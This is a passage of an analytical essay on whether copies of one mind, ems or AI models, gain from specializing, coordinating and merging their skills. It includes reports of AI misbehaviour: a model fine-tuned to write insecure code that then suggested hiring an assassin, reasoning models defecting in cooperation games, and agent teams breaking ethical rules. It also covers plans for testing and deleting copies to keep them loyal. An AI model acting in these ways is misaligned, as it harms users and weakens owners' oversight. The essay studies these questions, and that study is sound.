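An em running at a thousand times human speed could finish 1,333 years of study in sixteen months, and because hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, the faster run would cost about the same in total. But the em's mind would still age by 1,333 years. In his 2016 book, Hanson expects ems to become inflexible with experience, as other complex adaptive systems do, and to lose out to younger ems within a few centuries of subjective time. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put a long-lived em's useful career at perhaps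 one century. Both figures are guesses about minds that nobody has built, but even the longer one is well short of 1,333 years.

Suppose an em can learn for only a century. If it spends that century studying all the tasks and its owner then copies it, the lineage's output in the example falls from 385 to about 154, still four times what the separately trained generalists make. To get back to 385, the owner could fork the em before training and teach each of 14 forks a fourteenth of the tasks. If ems could learn for three centuries, five forks would be enough. An em that has used up its useful years on study has none left for a job, so saved copies of the forks would have to do the work. Hanson's 1994 essay suggested saving backups from before a critical age for much this reason, and short-lived copies made from such a backup could fill this role.

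AI models can get around most of this delay. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The training chips process different parts of the material at the same time and update one shared set of weights, so the model can learn law and chemistry in the same week. Skills that a model could learn only by doing a job, where each step depends on the last, would still take time.

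A mind's capacity limits how much it can hold, however long it studies. Becker and Murphy assume that limited human capacities make it increasingly hard to add knowledge to one person, and in their model specialization partly offsets this. In a 1994 essay, Hanson raised the possibility that uploads would become less and less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years. An AI developer can add capacity by building a network with more weights, but a larger network generally takes more compute to run.

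That makes breadth expensive for AI models, but probably not for ems. An em should cost about the same to run whether it knows one trade or ten, since its whole brain has to run either way. A developer can use distillation to teach a smaller network what a larger one does on a narrow range of tasks. This takes extra training, but the smaller network is cheaper to run, so distillation saves money if that network works enough hours. Many current broad models cost less to run because they use only some of their weights for each word they produce.

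Skills may also interfere with each other. The extended model assumes that training for one task doesn't affect skill at the others, but someone who learns Portuguese after Spanish may start to mix the two up. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected to Shulman's idea of making all working copies from a single em. Hanson pointed out that the em with the best average over many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task. Skills can also help each other, in which case a generalist would do better than the model predicts. Experiments on retraining and merging AI models provide evidence on which effect is larger in them.

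Local knowledge is outside the model altogether, because no amount of training in advance can supply it.

### Spreading the cost of training

Hanson argues in his book that preparation and training take fewer resources per worker when one em trains and many copies then use what it learned. Suppose a worker with 40 years left could spend ten of them learning an advanced specialty and be 20 percent more productive afterward. A single person would lose output by doing this, because the remaining 30 years would produce only as much as 36 years at the old rate. But if an em's lineage has a total of 4,000 years to use, ten years of study leave 3,990 years of work, which produce as much as 4,788 years would have without the specialty. The study increases total output for any lineage that has more than 60 years to use.

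Copying also makes it practical to train several candidates and keep only the best. Hanson expects em employers to want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees whose productivity varies a lot, since one outstanding trainee can be copied to fill the whole workforce. If twenty forks each study for ten years, the lineage with 4,000 years to use has 3,800 left for work. That is about 5 percent less than after training a single fork, so training twenty is worthwhile if the best is more than about 5 percent better than an average trainee. Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the most successful as the template for the next generation.

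Both generalists and specialists can make these savings. But once a lineage works enough hours to make training a negligible cost, small differences in quality or running cost start to determine which mind gets the job. If an hour of work is worth $10, a specialist that is 1 percent better than the generalist adds 10 cents an hour. That would repay $3 million of training after 30 million hours, which is more than any human could work in a career but not much for a widely used AI model.

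A copied specialist also doesn't need enough customers to keep it busy full-time. A doctor who treats only one rare liver disease has to live near a large number of patients or travel between them. An em with the same training could be stored at almost no cost until a patient needed it, and ten copies could run at once if ten patients did. Rare skills that no city could support today might then be worth teaching.

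This may be why Hanson expects em firms to have more specific job roles than firms have now. In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson also describes a natural efficient scale of training, at which all the workers doing some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em. The best width of that range depends on the limits on learning. If an em can learn for only a century, the lineage with 100 careers' worth of time needs 14 specialties to reach the model's optimal depth of training. A lineage with 10,000 careers' worth would need about 1,334, because a larger workforce justifies deeper training in every task, and one em could complete only a small fraction of that training.

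All of those specialists could be forks of one em. They would have an advantage over specialists who trained separately, because the original could acquire its general knowledge before forking. Suppose everyone needs eight years of general schooling, a fifth of a career, before training for a task. A hundred people would spend 800 years on this schooling, which would reduce their output as specialists from 385 to about 275. A hundred forks would need the eight years only once and would produce about 384.

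## Whether copies of one mind cooperate more cheaply than strangers

Premise 3 of the argument for a single lineage was that work within a lineage costs no more to coordinate than work between lineages. Several writers expect coordination within a lineage to cost far less, because copies of one mind want the same things. If so, a lineage could take over work from outsiders even where the outsiders did it somewhat better. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1930s, because the cost of coordinating people helps determine how large firms become.

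### Why firms exist and what limits them

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why managers direct resources within firms when economic theory held that prices do this. A worker who moves from one department to another, for example, usually does so because a manager gave an order. Coase's explanation was that using markets has costs. Buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they often can't specify far in advance exactly what they will need. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow orders within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later.

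Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought each extra transaction might cost more to organize as a firm grows, and its managers might make more mistakes about where to use resources. Large firms might also have to pay more for some of what they need, for example because people like running their own small businesses. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm. Coase expected internal costs to rise faster when transactions are far apart or very different, or when prices are likely to change.

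The telephone makes a distant branch easier to manage, so Coase expected it to make firms larger. In a footnote he added that it also makes markets cheaper to use, and that firms would shrink if this second effect were larger. Premise 3 needs the same kind of comparison, because AIs that exchange information quickly with their own copies can probably exchange it quickly with other AIs too.

*An Economy of AI Agents* gives reasons why the usual limits on firms might not apply to AI. People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words. Most also dislike work, so firms pay to monitor them, whereas developers might be able to build agents that don't want to shirk. The chapter cites a model in which falling organizational costs push an economy quite suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that span many industries. But these reasons apply to AI agents of any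 lineage, so copying could add a further advantage only if it made agents share the same aims.

### Dai's argument from shared aims

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one mind would cooperate more cheaply than strangers. Many industries favor large companies because they can spread their fixed costs over more output. Companies still stop growing at some point, which Dai attributed to coordination costs that rise faster than the number of people involved. Dai thought most of these costs arise because people want different things. Managers have to monitor employees who would rather do something else, and people hide information that others could use against them. If every worker in a company were an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, almost all of these costs would disappear.

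Dai also thought that companies' differing aims waste resources. Suppose a chipmaker with no competitors can make one more chip for $10 but charges $30, because most buyers will pay that. A carmaker that would gain only $20 from the chip does without it, so $10 of value is lost. The chipmaker would profit from selling that one chip for $19, but if it offered a discount to anyone who claimed to value a chip at only $20, every buyer would claim that. Copies of one AGI that ran both companies could tell each other the true figures and transfer the chip at cost.

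Dai took this reasoning to its limit and saw no efficiency reason against letting copies of one AGI control everything. Dai expected some countries to notice this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one that answers to a supreme leader or a small group.

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so the system could avoid much of the inefficiency that limits human organizations. He also thought such "perfectly loyal parts" would help it keep secrets, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

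Dai explains the limits on firms differently from Coase. Coase mostly had in mind overstretched managers making mistakes, which could happen even if everyone in the company were completely loyal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments. Shah had difficulty in large companies mainly because the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, rather than because people had different aims. Loyal copies would still have to spend time explaining the plan to each other. Shah added that difficulties might also arise because different parts of an organization are good at different things.

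Dai replied that a company with fully loyal staff could run each division as if it were a separate company. The chief executive would step in only in the rare cases where divisions could gain by coordinating, an arrangement Dai took from Hanson. Nobody would need to understand the whole plan, and a merger could still add some value. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so nobody could learn from which ones succeed and which fail. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. That is harder in the case Shah had been imagining, where the division is the only supplier of something the rest of the company needs.

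By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that differing aims cause most of the difficulty in coordinating. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that even minds with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Dai had asked Hanson what else makes coordination hard but received no answer.

### Williamson's puzzle

The economist Oliver Williamson called this arrangement "selective intervention" and thought that human firms could not make it work. Suppose a large firm buys a small supplier and leaves it alone, except where stepping in would bring a net gain. The combined firm would never do worse than the two did separately, and it would sometimes do better. If firms could keep doing this, one of them would eventually own everything. No firm does, so the arrangement must fail in practice.

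Williamson, in the lecture for his 2009 Nobel prize, listed four promises that the arrangement depends on:

1. The buyer lets the supplier's managers go on keeping what their division earns, so that they still have a reason to work hard.
2. The managers take proper care of equipment that they no longer own.
3. The buyer intervenes only when it expects a net gain.
4. The buyer reports the gains from intervening honestly and shares them as agreed.

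None of these promises is self-enforcing. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift profit to its own side. Poor maintenance takes time to show up, and it is hard to prove who was at fault.

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, pointed out that most of these problems come from how a merger changes people's incentives and have little to do with any cost of intervening. He also questioned whether markets are always better than firms at making people keep promises, and suggested that firms may do better where courts are unreliable. *More on Selective Intervention* describes later research, including a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where interventions from above made it hard to sustain a very flat and decentralized organization. A game-theory paper found that a well-behaved headquarters usually has to pass up some chances to create value.

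Williamson's puzzle mostly supports Dai's diagnosis. A division head who wants exactly what the owner wants will work hard without a share of the profits, look after the machines, and not care how the accounts divide the gains. With loyal copies in both positions, three of the promises become unnecessary. If the buyer broke the promise to intervene only when it helps, it would be by mistake, not out of self-interest. A chief executive with good intentions but too little information can still do a lot of damage. The bigger uncertainty is whether copies would stay loyal at all.

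### How ems might stay loyal to each other

An em starts with the aims of the person whose brain it copies, and those usually include staying alive and getting paid. Two copies of a selfish person have the same character but want different things, since each wants the money for itself. Shulman's superorganisms therefore depend on finding or producing ems who put shared aims first. Shulman described several steps that would help:

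1. The group does its work with short-lived copies of a saved em. For a longer job, it lets a copy learn what the work requires, saves that copy, and starts further copies from the new saved state.
2. It runs many copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software directly, to find out where their loyalties lie.
3. It deletes each working copy after a limited time, before experience can change the copy's values, and replaces it with a fresh one from the tested state.
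4. It limits how many copies it makes, so that it can earn back what it spent on training and experiments.

The last step replaces patents. If an improved em copied itself as much as it could, wages would fall to about the cost of hardware, as they do for Hanson's contract lawyers, and whoever paid for the improvement would get little back. A software company would ask the courts to stop unlicensed copying. Shulman thought this would be difficult with ems, because labor is such a large part of business spending that the temptation to pirate them would be enormous. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying voluntarily, like a cartel in which nobody cheats.

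Shulman also gave reasons to think that some people would accept these terms. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may not mind deletion much if a copy from last night carries on. Even an em who cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about each other. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about both.

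Once wages are close to the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid other ems for the machines they run on. Shulman thought this could lead superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

Deleting copies, however, also discards what they learn on the job. A lawyer em who is reset to the same saved state every evening never learns which clerk at the hospital answers the phone. The group could save the lawyer again after a month of work, but it would also save any changes in the lawyer's values. It would then have to repeat its tests or decide how much local knowledge to give up to keep the lawyer loyal.

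### Hanson's replies

Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values. In the Overcoming Bias post he compared ems to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough, and who lost out to others that used resources better without having to love them. Before copying itself, an em could even agree that the copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

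Hanson argued that em clans would also need property rights to protect themselves from one another, and that once a legal system exists, applying it within a clan costs little.

This seems right about moving hardware from less productive ems to more productive ones, but it is less convincing about deletion and piracy. A copy that agreed to be deleted may later change its mind, and someone then has to enforce the contract against an em with every reason to resist. Shulman's worry about piracy also concerns weak enforcement. As in Foss's point about unreliable courts, shared aims help most where contracts work badly.

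Hanson also argued that shared values don't guarantee coordinated action. He gave no examples, but Shah's description of a company plan too complicated to understand illustrates the point well. Two loyal firefighters who can't contact each other, for example, may both drive to the same fire and leave another burning.

Keeping values identical might also take a lot of resources. Hanson observed that evolution and human organizations achieve much more value sharing within one brain or team than across a species or nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a great deal of work. Human minds already suit loyal teams fairly well, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. Hanson concluded that em organizations might be somewhat larger than today's but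 would not grow to cover a whole civilization. Copies can be restored from a saved file, unlike members of a species or nation, which weakens the comparison with evolution. But his point about parts that adapt separately still applies to any copy that keeps what it learns.

Hanson's last objection comes from the history of family clans, which lived and worked together for generations in farming societies and cooperated closely. Industrial work required people to change jobs and cities and to deal fairly with colleagues from other families, which weakened the clans and reduced this cooperation. Strong clans hire their own members even when outsiders would do the job better. Hanson expects copies of one person to have even stronger reasons to favor each other, so he thinks em firms and cities will watch for clan nepotism and avoid depending on any one clan.

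Dai accepted part of this for ems. If an em superorganism gives each job to whichever em does it best, it ends up with many people with different values. If it uses only one person's copies, it loses productivity. Dai thought AGI could mostly avoid this trade-off, because copies of one AGI could specialize in different areas and probably keep the same aims.

### What today's AI models do

Some evidence suggests that specialized copies of an AI model may not keep the same aims. *An Economy of AI Agents* mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The retrained model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which it had not done before. It suggested, for example, that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Harmful code is unusual training data, and a copy retrained on tax law might show no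 such change. But Dai's argument depends on retraining leaving a model's aims unchanged, and here narrow retraining changed the model's behavior far outside the task.

Most copies at work today are shallow forks with identical weights. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. In a two-player game, each player's score for the round was

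10 − *C* + 0.8*T*,

where *C* is the player's own contribution and *T* is the total in the pot. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The two scores add up to 20 + 0.6*T*, however, so an owner who collected both would want both players to contribute everything.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put the collective good first, all four models contributed less on average when told they were playing themselves, by 2.3 points a round for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Qwen3. When both had selfish instructions, all four contributed more when told this, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. In a second study, which reworded the instructions and stopped reminding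 the models who their opponent was, most of the differences fell below one point.

In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together, and knowing this only sometimes led them to contribute more. Copies of Sonnet 4 with instructions to favor the group contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly, and Llama 4 copies with selfish instructions contributed less. Llama 4 copies with neutral instructions reduced their contributions toward zero over time, whether or not they knew.

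These are small games with nothing at stake, and the models are much weaker than current ones. Scoring each copy separately also encourages competition, which a firm could avoid by giving its copies one shared score. Still, if identical weights were enough to give copies a common aim, the four copies of Llama 4 should have kept contributing.

More capable models may not be more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length cooperated less in public goods games than models without that training. When cooperation broke down, the models had usually been reasoning about how to maximize their own payoff. According to Long and Teplica's summary of the study, seven models played 15 rounds, and OpenAI's o1 models often held back contributions while the non-reasoning models mostly cooperated.

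Experiments modeled on real companies give better evidence of whether agents carry out an owner's wishes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy that proposed business solutions, and others as a software company that built products. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but were worse at following ethical rules. According to Shen and colleagues, agents that worked on a narrow piece of a problem overlooked rules that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

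Shah's point about communication helps explain this. An agent can do its own piece of work faithfully and still help break a rule that nobody attached to that piece. The owner may therefore get a result they didn't want even if every agent in the team started with the same aims. Since the teams also had better business results, greater competence alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Adding a manager doesn't necessarily help, because it may fall for the same tricks as the worker. In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop, Anthropic added another agent as its chief executive. A journalist whose newsroom hosted one of the shops reported in To Vima that within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for marketing, and that the journalists had also staged a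 boardroom coup against the AI chief executive. Neither agent seems to have had aims that conflicted with making a profit, but both were too easy to talk out of it.

These problems are harder to fix because it is difficult to tell what an AI model is aiming at. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that developers can design a reward so that agents don't shirk, but can't be sure what the trained agents are optimizing. Shulman's tests for loyalty would face the same problem. Copying does make testing easier, because an owner who has tested one copy thoroughly has learned a good deal about every other copy with the same weights and similar instructions.

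### One lineage with many owners

Dai's argument is about copies that all serve one person, but copies of today's models serve whoever rents them, and renters often want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents posted goods for sale on behalf of different people, made each other offers and closed deals, without consulting anyone once the market had opened. In two of the market's four versions, every agent used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. These agents still had to bargain because the goods belonged to different people.

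The costs that remain therefore depend on owners as well as lineages:

| | One lineage | Several lineages |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Explaining and checking work; correcting copies whose aims have drifted | The same, plus getting different minds to serve the same aims |
| Several owners | Explaining and checking work; bargaining between owners and enforcing their deals | The same, plus learning how an unfamiliar mind behaves |

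Most of Dai's savings come from replacing several owners with one, which removes the bargaining. The chipmaker and the carmaker could transfer chips at cost if one person owned both, even if each used a different but obedient AI, but not if they had separate owners who both rented Claude.

Cooperating with strangers may also get easier. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by betraying the other. In another study, AI agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. Shulman suggested that two superorganisms that don't trust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from both. The inspectors would regularly return to a saved state, so neither side could use them to steal secrets.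 Dai had earlier proposed that AGIs with different values might coordinate by agreeing to merge their goals. If methods like these work, copies of one mind lose part of their advantage over strangers.

Dai's conclusion about countries also needs more than economies of scale. Suppose several countries have AI of similar quality, and each finds that its economy runs best on copies of a single system. If they all adopted such a system, perhaps even the same one, none would pull ahead as a result. For one country to dominate, its AI would have to be much better than everyone else's, or the others would have to refuse to centralize. Dai had the second case in mind and thought that countries that refused would fall behind economically and lose influence. Shah doubted that this would put much pressure on governments, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear unless somebody conquers it. Dai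 also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, partly on theoretical grounds, and admitted that this was a warning about arguments like Dai's own.

A single lineage used by many owners can still give one party a lot of power. If everyone rents the same model and one company keeps the weights, that company can raise its price or cut customers off. But this power would come from the company being hard to replace, so it wouldn't depend on the copies cooperating better than strangers do.

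Premise 3 is plausible when the copies have one owner. They start with the same skills and background knowledge, and what the owner learns about one copy applies to the rest. The stronger claim, that coordination costs within a lineage would be close to zero, fits poorly with the experiments on today's models and would require every retrained fork to keep its original aims. If Becker and Murphy's coordination cost, *C*(*n*), falls but stays above zero, the best team has more specialists, who might all be forks of one mind.

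## Whether what specialized copies learn can be put back into one mind

An owner who copies one mind into many specialists soon has copies that know different things. If the owner keeps them separate, they gradually become a population of different workers. The owner could instead try to combine what they have learned in a single mind and send out new copies that know all of it. If the owner could keep doing this, the copies would stay close to one mind however many jobs they did.

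In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson doubted that ems could combine what their copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge the adaptations of copies that have specialized in different tasks. A superorganism that relies on short-lived copies of one saved em would have to keep one copy's experience and discard the rest. Hanson thought this could greatly reduce innovation, and that the copy assigned to each job might also do it worse than a specialist.

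The saved em could try to study everything its copies had learned, but Hanson expects ems to become inflexible with experience. The ems in his 2016 book have only narrow ways of sharing what they know. They can read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Two ems can also send short-lived copies of themselves into a sealed system that outputs only a single yes or no. One em can use this to show the other that they would agree if they both knew some secret, but the second em gets only the conclusion and none of the skill behind it.

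In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a central AI model, called "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that constantly sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn, much as Tesla's self-driving software learns from millions of drivers. The copies might pass on what they learn as written summaries or as the internal representations that networks compute with, or somebody might edit the central model's weights directly. Patel still expects the copies to be highly specialized, because complex skills seem to take up many weights. Facts take up few weights, so the copies could share most of them. A model with only 7 billion weights already stores more about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows.

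Nobody can test Hanson's objection on ems. AI developers, however, have been trying to merge specialized copies for several years.

### How developers merge AI models

The simplest method is to average the weights. Suppose one weight in the original model is 1.0, a fork trained on law raised it to 1.4, and a fork trained on chemistry lowered it to 0.8. The average of all three is about 1.07, which keeps little of either change.

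A second method, called task arithmetic, adds up the changes. If *w*₀ is the original weight and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the forks' weights, the merged weight is

*w*₀ + *s* · [(*w*₁ − *w*₀) + (*w*₂ − *w*₀)],

where *s* sets how much of the changes to keep. With *s* at 0.5, the merged weight is 1.1. The forks still pull in opposite directions, and a model has billions of weights where this can happen. More elaborate methods try to settle such conflicts, for example by keeping only the largest changes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on four families of models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each original. Only plain task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the original and all twelve versions.

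Distillation combines the forks' behavior in a student model, whose weights are found by training. Several developers now use a form called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student first writes its own answer to a question. If the question is about law, the law specialist then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible word at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. Chemistry questions go to the chemistry specialist, and other subjects are handled the same way. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts instead of answers written by others.

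Developers can also avoid merging by freezing the original model and training a small add-on for each job. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but an add-on can represent a change to it with two tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, that have only 131,072 weights in total. Developers can then keep one copy of the original in memory and switch add-ons for different jobs. The forks share almost all their weights, but nothing learned in one add-on is transferred to another.

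A different design reduces the computation needed to run a single broad model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, to process each word or piece of a word. In most of its layers, part of the network selects 6 of 384 small subnetworks to use alongside one that is always on. Engineers call these subnetworks "experts", which is a bit misleading because they train together and the selection changes from word to word. The design weakens one of the four things that favor specialists, the extra computing resources needed to run a broad mind, although the hardware still has to hold all 1.6 trillion weights.

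### How new training damages old skills

When a developer retrains a model, the new training may change weights that older skills depend on, causing damage that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a "see-saw effect" in which merging methods that improve one field often make another worse. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), interference between fields is one reason leading developers train separate specialists before combining them. Forking lets each specialist learn without disturbing the others, but the interference returns when they are merged.

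How much a model forgets depends on how it learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it practices reproducing example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two across several tasks, model sizes and families, and found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting for similarly strong results on the new task, mainly because the model learned from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting can be predicted from how far the retrained model's answers on the new task have drifted from the original model's.

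*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked for damage inside a 3-billion-weight model retrained to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model faster but disrupted more of the circuits its earlier skills relied on.

These results pose a difficulty for Patel's central model, which would learn mostly from what other copies did. *Retaining by Doing* concludes that a model is more likely to lose existing skills when it learns from other agents' experience than from its own attempts. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by making the student try every task itself. That is practical for a math problem, but if a specialist spent three days repairing a large program, the student has to attempt the repair again. *Replay, Don't Resample* therefore proposes training the student on saved records of the specialists' work, which takes less computation for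 long tasks but may lose some of the protection against forgetting.

### What happened when developers merged specialists

In 2025, DeepSeek used specialized copies of a model to train a single leading model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company trained copies of one base model to specialize in six fields, including mathematics, programming and searching for information, and trained others for writing and general questions. These specialists then produced training material for the final model. The paper reports that models trained on this material were only marginally worse than each specialist in its own field, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

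For its next model, DeepSeek switched to on-policy distillation, with more than ten specialists as teachers. The Korean company Upstage did the same with twelve (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Merging specialized copies is therefore already an ordinary step in making some large models.

DeepSeek also kept one version separate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning tasks and with a smaller penalty for long reasoning. This version reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

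In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one model at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The specialists' fields included following instructions, interpreting images and video, general reasoning, and business tasks that require software tools. Heavy retraining had moved them further from the original model than the specialists in most earlier studies. The researchers then merged them in several ways and measured how much of their average improvement the merged model kept.

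| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before specialization | 70.10 | 0% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain average of the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Best method of merging weights | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier method of distillation | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
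| Six specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

Averaging kept 74 percent of the gain in business understanding, but the averaged model was worse than the original at general reasoning and at business tasks that use tools.

Liang and colleagues' own method uses the average only as a starting point. It then distills mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original model gets wrong, and gives every specialist equal influence. A frozen copy of the starting point serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. Without this teacher, the share of the gain recovered in the main round dropped by about 30 percentage points.

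General reasoning still lagged after that round, at 96.9 percent of the specialist's score. A second, short round raised it to 99.6 percent, while the skills that Liang and colleagues call business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by about a point, so the trade-off between skills had shrunk but not disappeared. The merged model outscored the specialist in images and video.

Merging was also cheap. The two rounds took 585 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1,800 at the hourly prices Denain and Wu assume, not counting the cost of training the specialists. A frontier model would cost far more to merge because it is much larger.

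An owner could instead keep all the specialists and send each task to the right one. Storing them costs almost nothing, but keeping them all ready to run takes a lot of expensive memory. Upstage couldn't fit its twelve specialists on its chips at once during training, so it kept one there and swapped the others in from ordinary memory as needed. A merged model can serve every kind of customer without swapping.

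Liang and colleagues' method requires all the specialists to share a design and descend from the same starting model. Such copies therefore have an advantage over unrelated models, which can learn from each other through ordinary distillation but can't begin by averaging their weights. That head start may be large. According to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a plain average of specialists in five fields scored as well as the original model did after 200 rounds of distillation.

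A shared ancestor makes specialized copies easier to merge, but less so as they diverge. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary multi-teacher distillation with a small model recovered the skills of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but struggled with specialists in medicine and tool use trained by supervised fine-tuning. Adding up the specialists' weight changes first gave better results. This fits the suggestion, from a reader of the essay on left and right brains, that copies might diverge until nobody can merge their weights. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, better methods let copies diverge further before merging failed.

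### Whether a merged model can use what it learned

A merged model can match its teachers on the kinds of questions it practiced without gaining all of their ability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this by distilling mathematics specialists into a model with 8 billion weights and then giving it harder problems, such as questions from an American competition. The distilled models reached 96 to 103 percent of their teachers' scores on the familiar kinds of problem, but scored 2 to 16 percent lower on the harder ones than the original model had before any of this training.

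The specialists had also forgotten some of their harder mathematics, and had forgotten more than their students. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the specialists with a larger general model that was good at the hard problems, the student still ended up nearly 4 percent worse than the original.

They also tested tasks that need two skills at once. One student learned coding from one teacher and working with long documents from another. It improved on tests of each skill alone, but on coding questions about long documents it did about as well as the original model and worse than either teacher. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18 to 24 percent below the best teacher.

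This is a serious weakness, since combining skills is much of the reason to merge. An owner with a good lawyer and a good doctor can already send each one the cases in its field. A merged mind is more useful when a single case needs two kinds of expertise, as with the doctor-economist that every hospital could copy.

The weakness doesn't seem permanent, however. When Wang and colleagues combined better teachers with broader training material, the losses on harder problems disappeared. Narrow practice therefore seems to explain much of the damage, and developers can broaden it if they have enough suitable material. The experiment used a small model, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to frontier systems.

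All these specialists were trained on large prepared sets of problems that somebody could check or score. A copy working at a shipping firm learns from events that happen once, and nobody gives it the right answers. Most of what it learns goes into notes and saved conversations, not into its weights. Other copies can read those notes immediately, so knowledge that can be written down is the easiest kind to merge. A sense of which customers are bluffing may be impossible to write down. To put that into the weights, a developer would have to turn a few ambiguous experiences into training material, and the successful merging experiments don't test whether this works.

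### A general model against a specialist

Even a perfect merge would only match the best specialists so far. A developer also has to decide whether to put further effort into specialists or into a better general model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the two approaches on difficult programming contests.

OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 had a rating of 1673 on the contest website Codeforces. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807. Engineers then designed a procedure that generated thousands of solutions, grouped those that behaved alike and chose which to submit. The complete system, o1-ioi, reached 2214. Specialization helped, but o3, a later general model, reached 2724 without the hand-designed procedure.

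The two systems also attempted the same problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary school students, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The specialist scored 213 points and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program before submitting it, by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the two programs' answers.

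The comparison was unequal because o3 was newer and had much more training. A specialized version of o3 might have done better still. But the specialist's lead lasted only until the next general model, so an owner would have had to recover the cost of training it before then.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialized two models of very different sizes. These are their average scores from a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems:

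| Model | Weights used per word | Before specializing | After specializing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 3 billion | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 55 billion | 45.5% | 50.7% |

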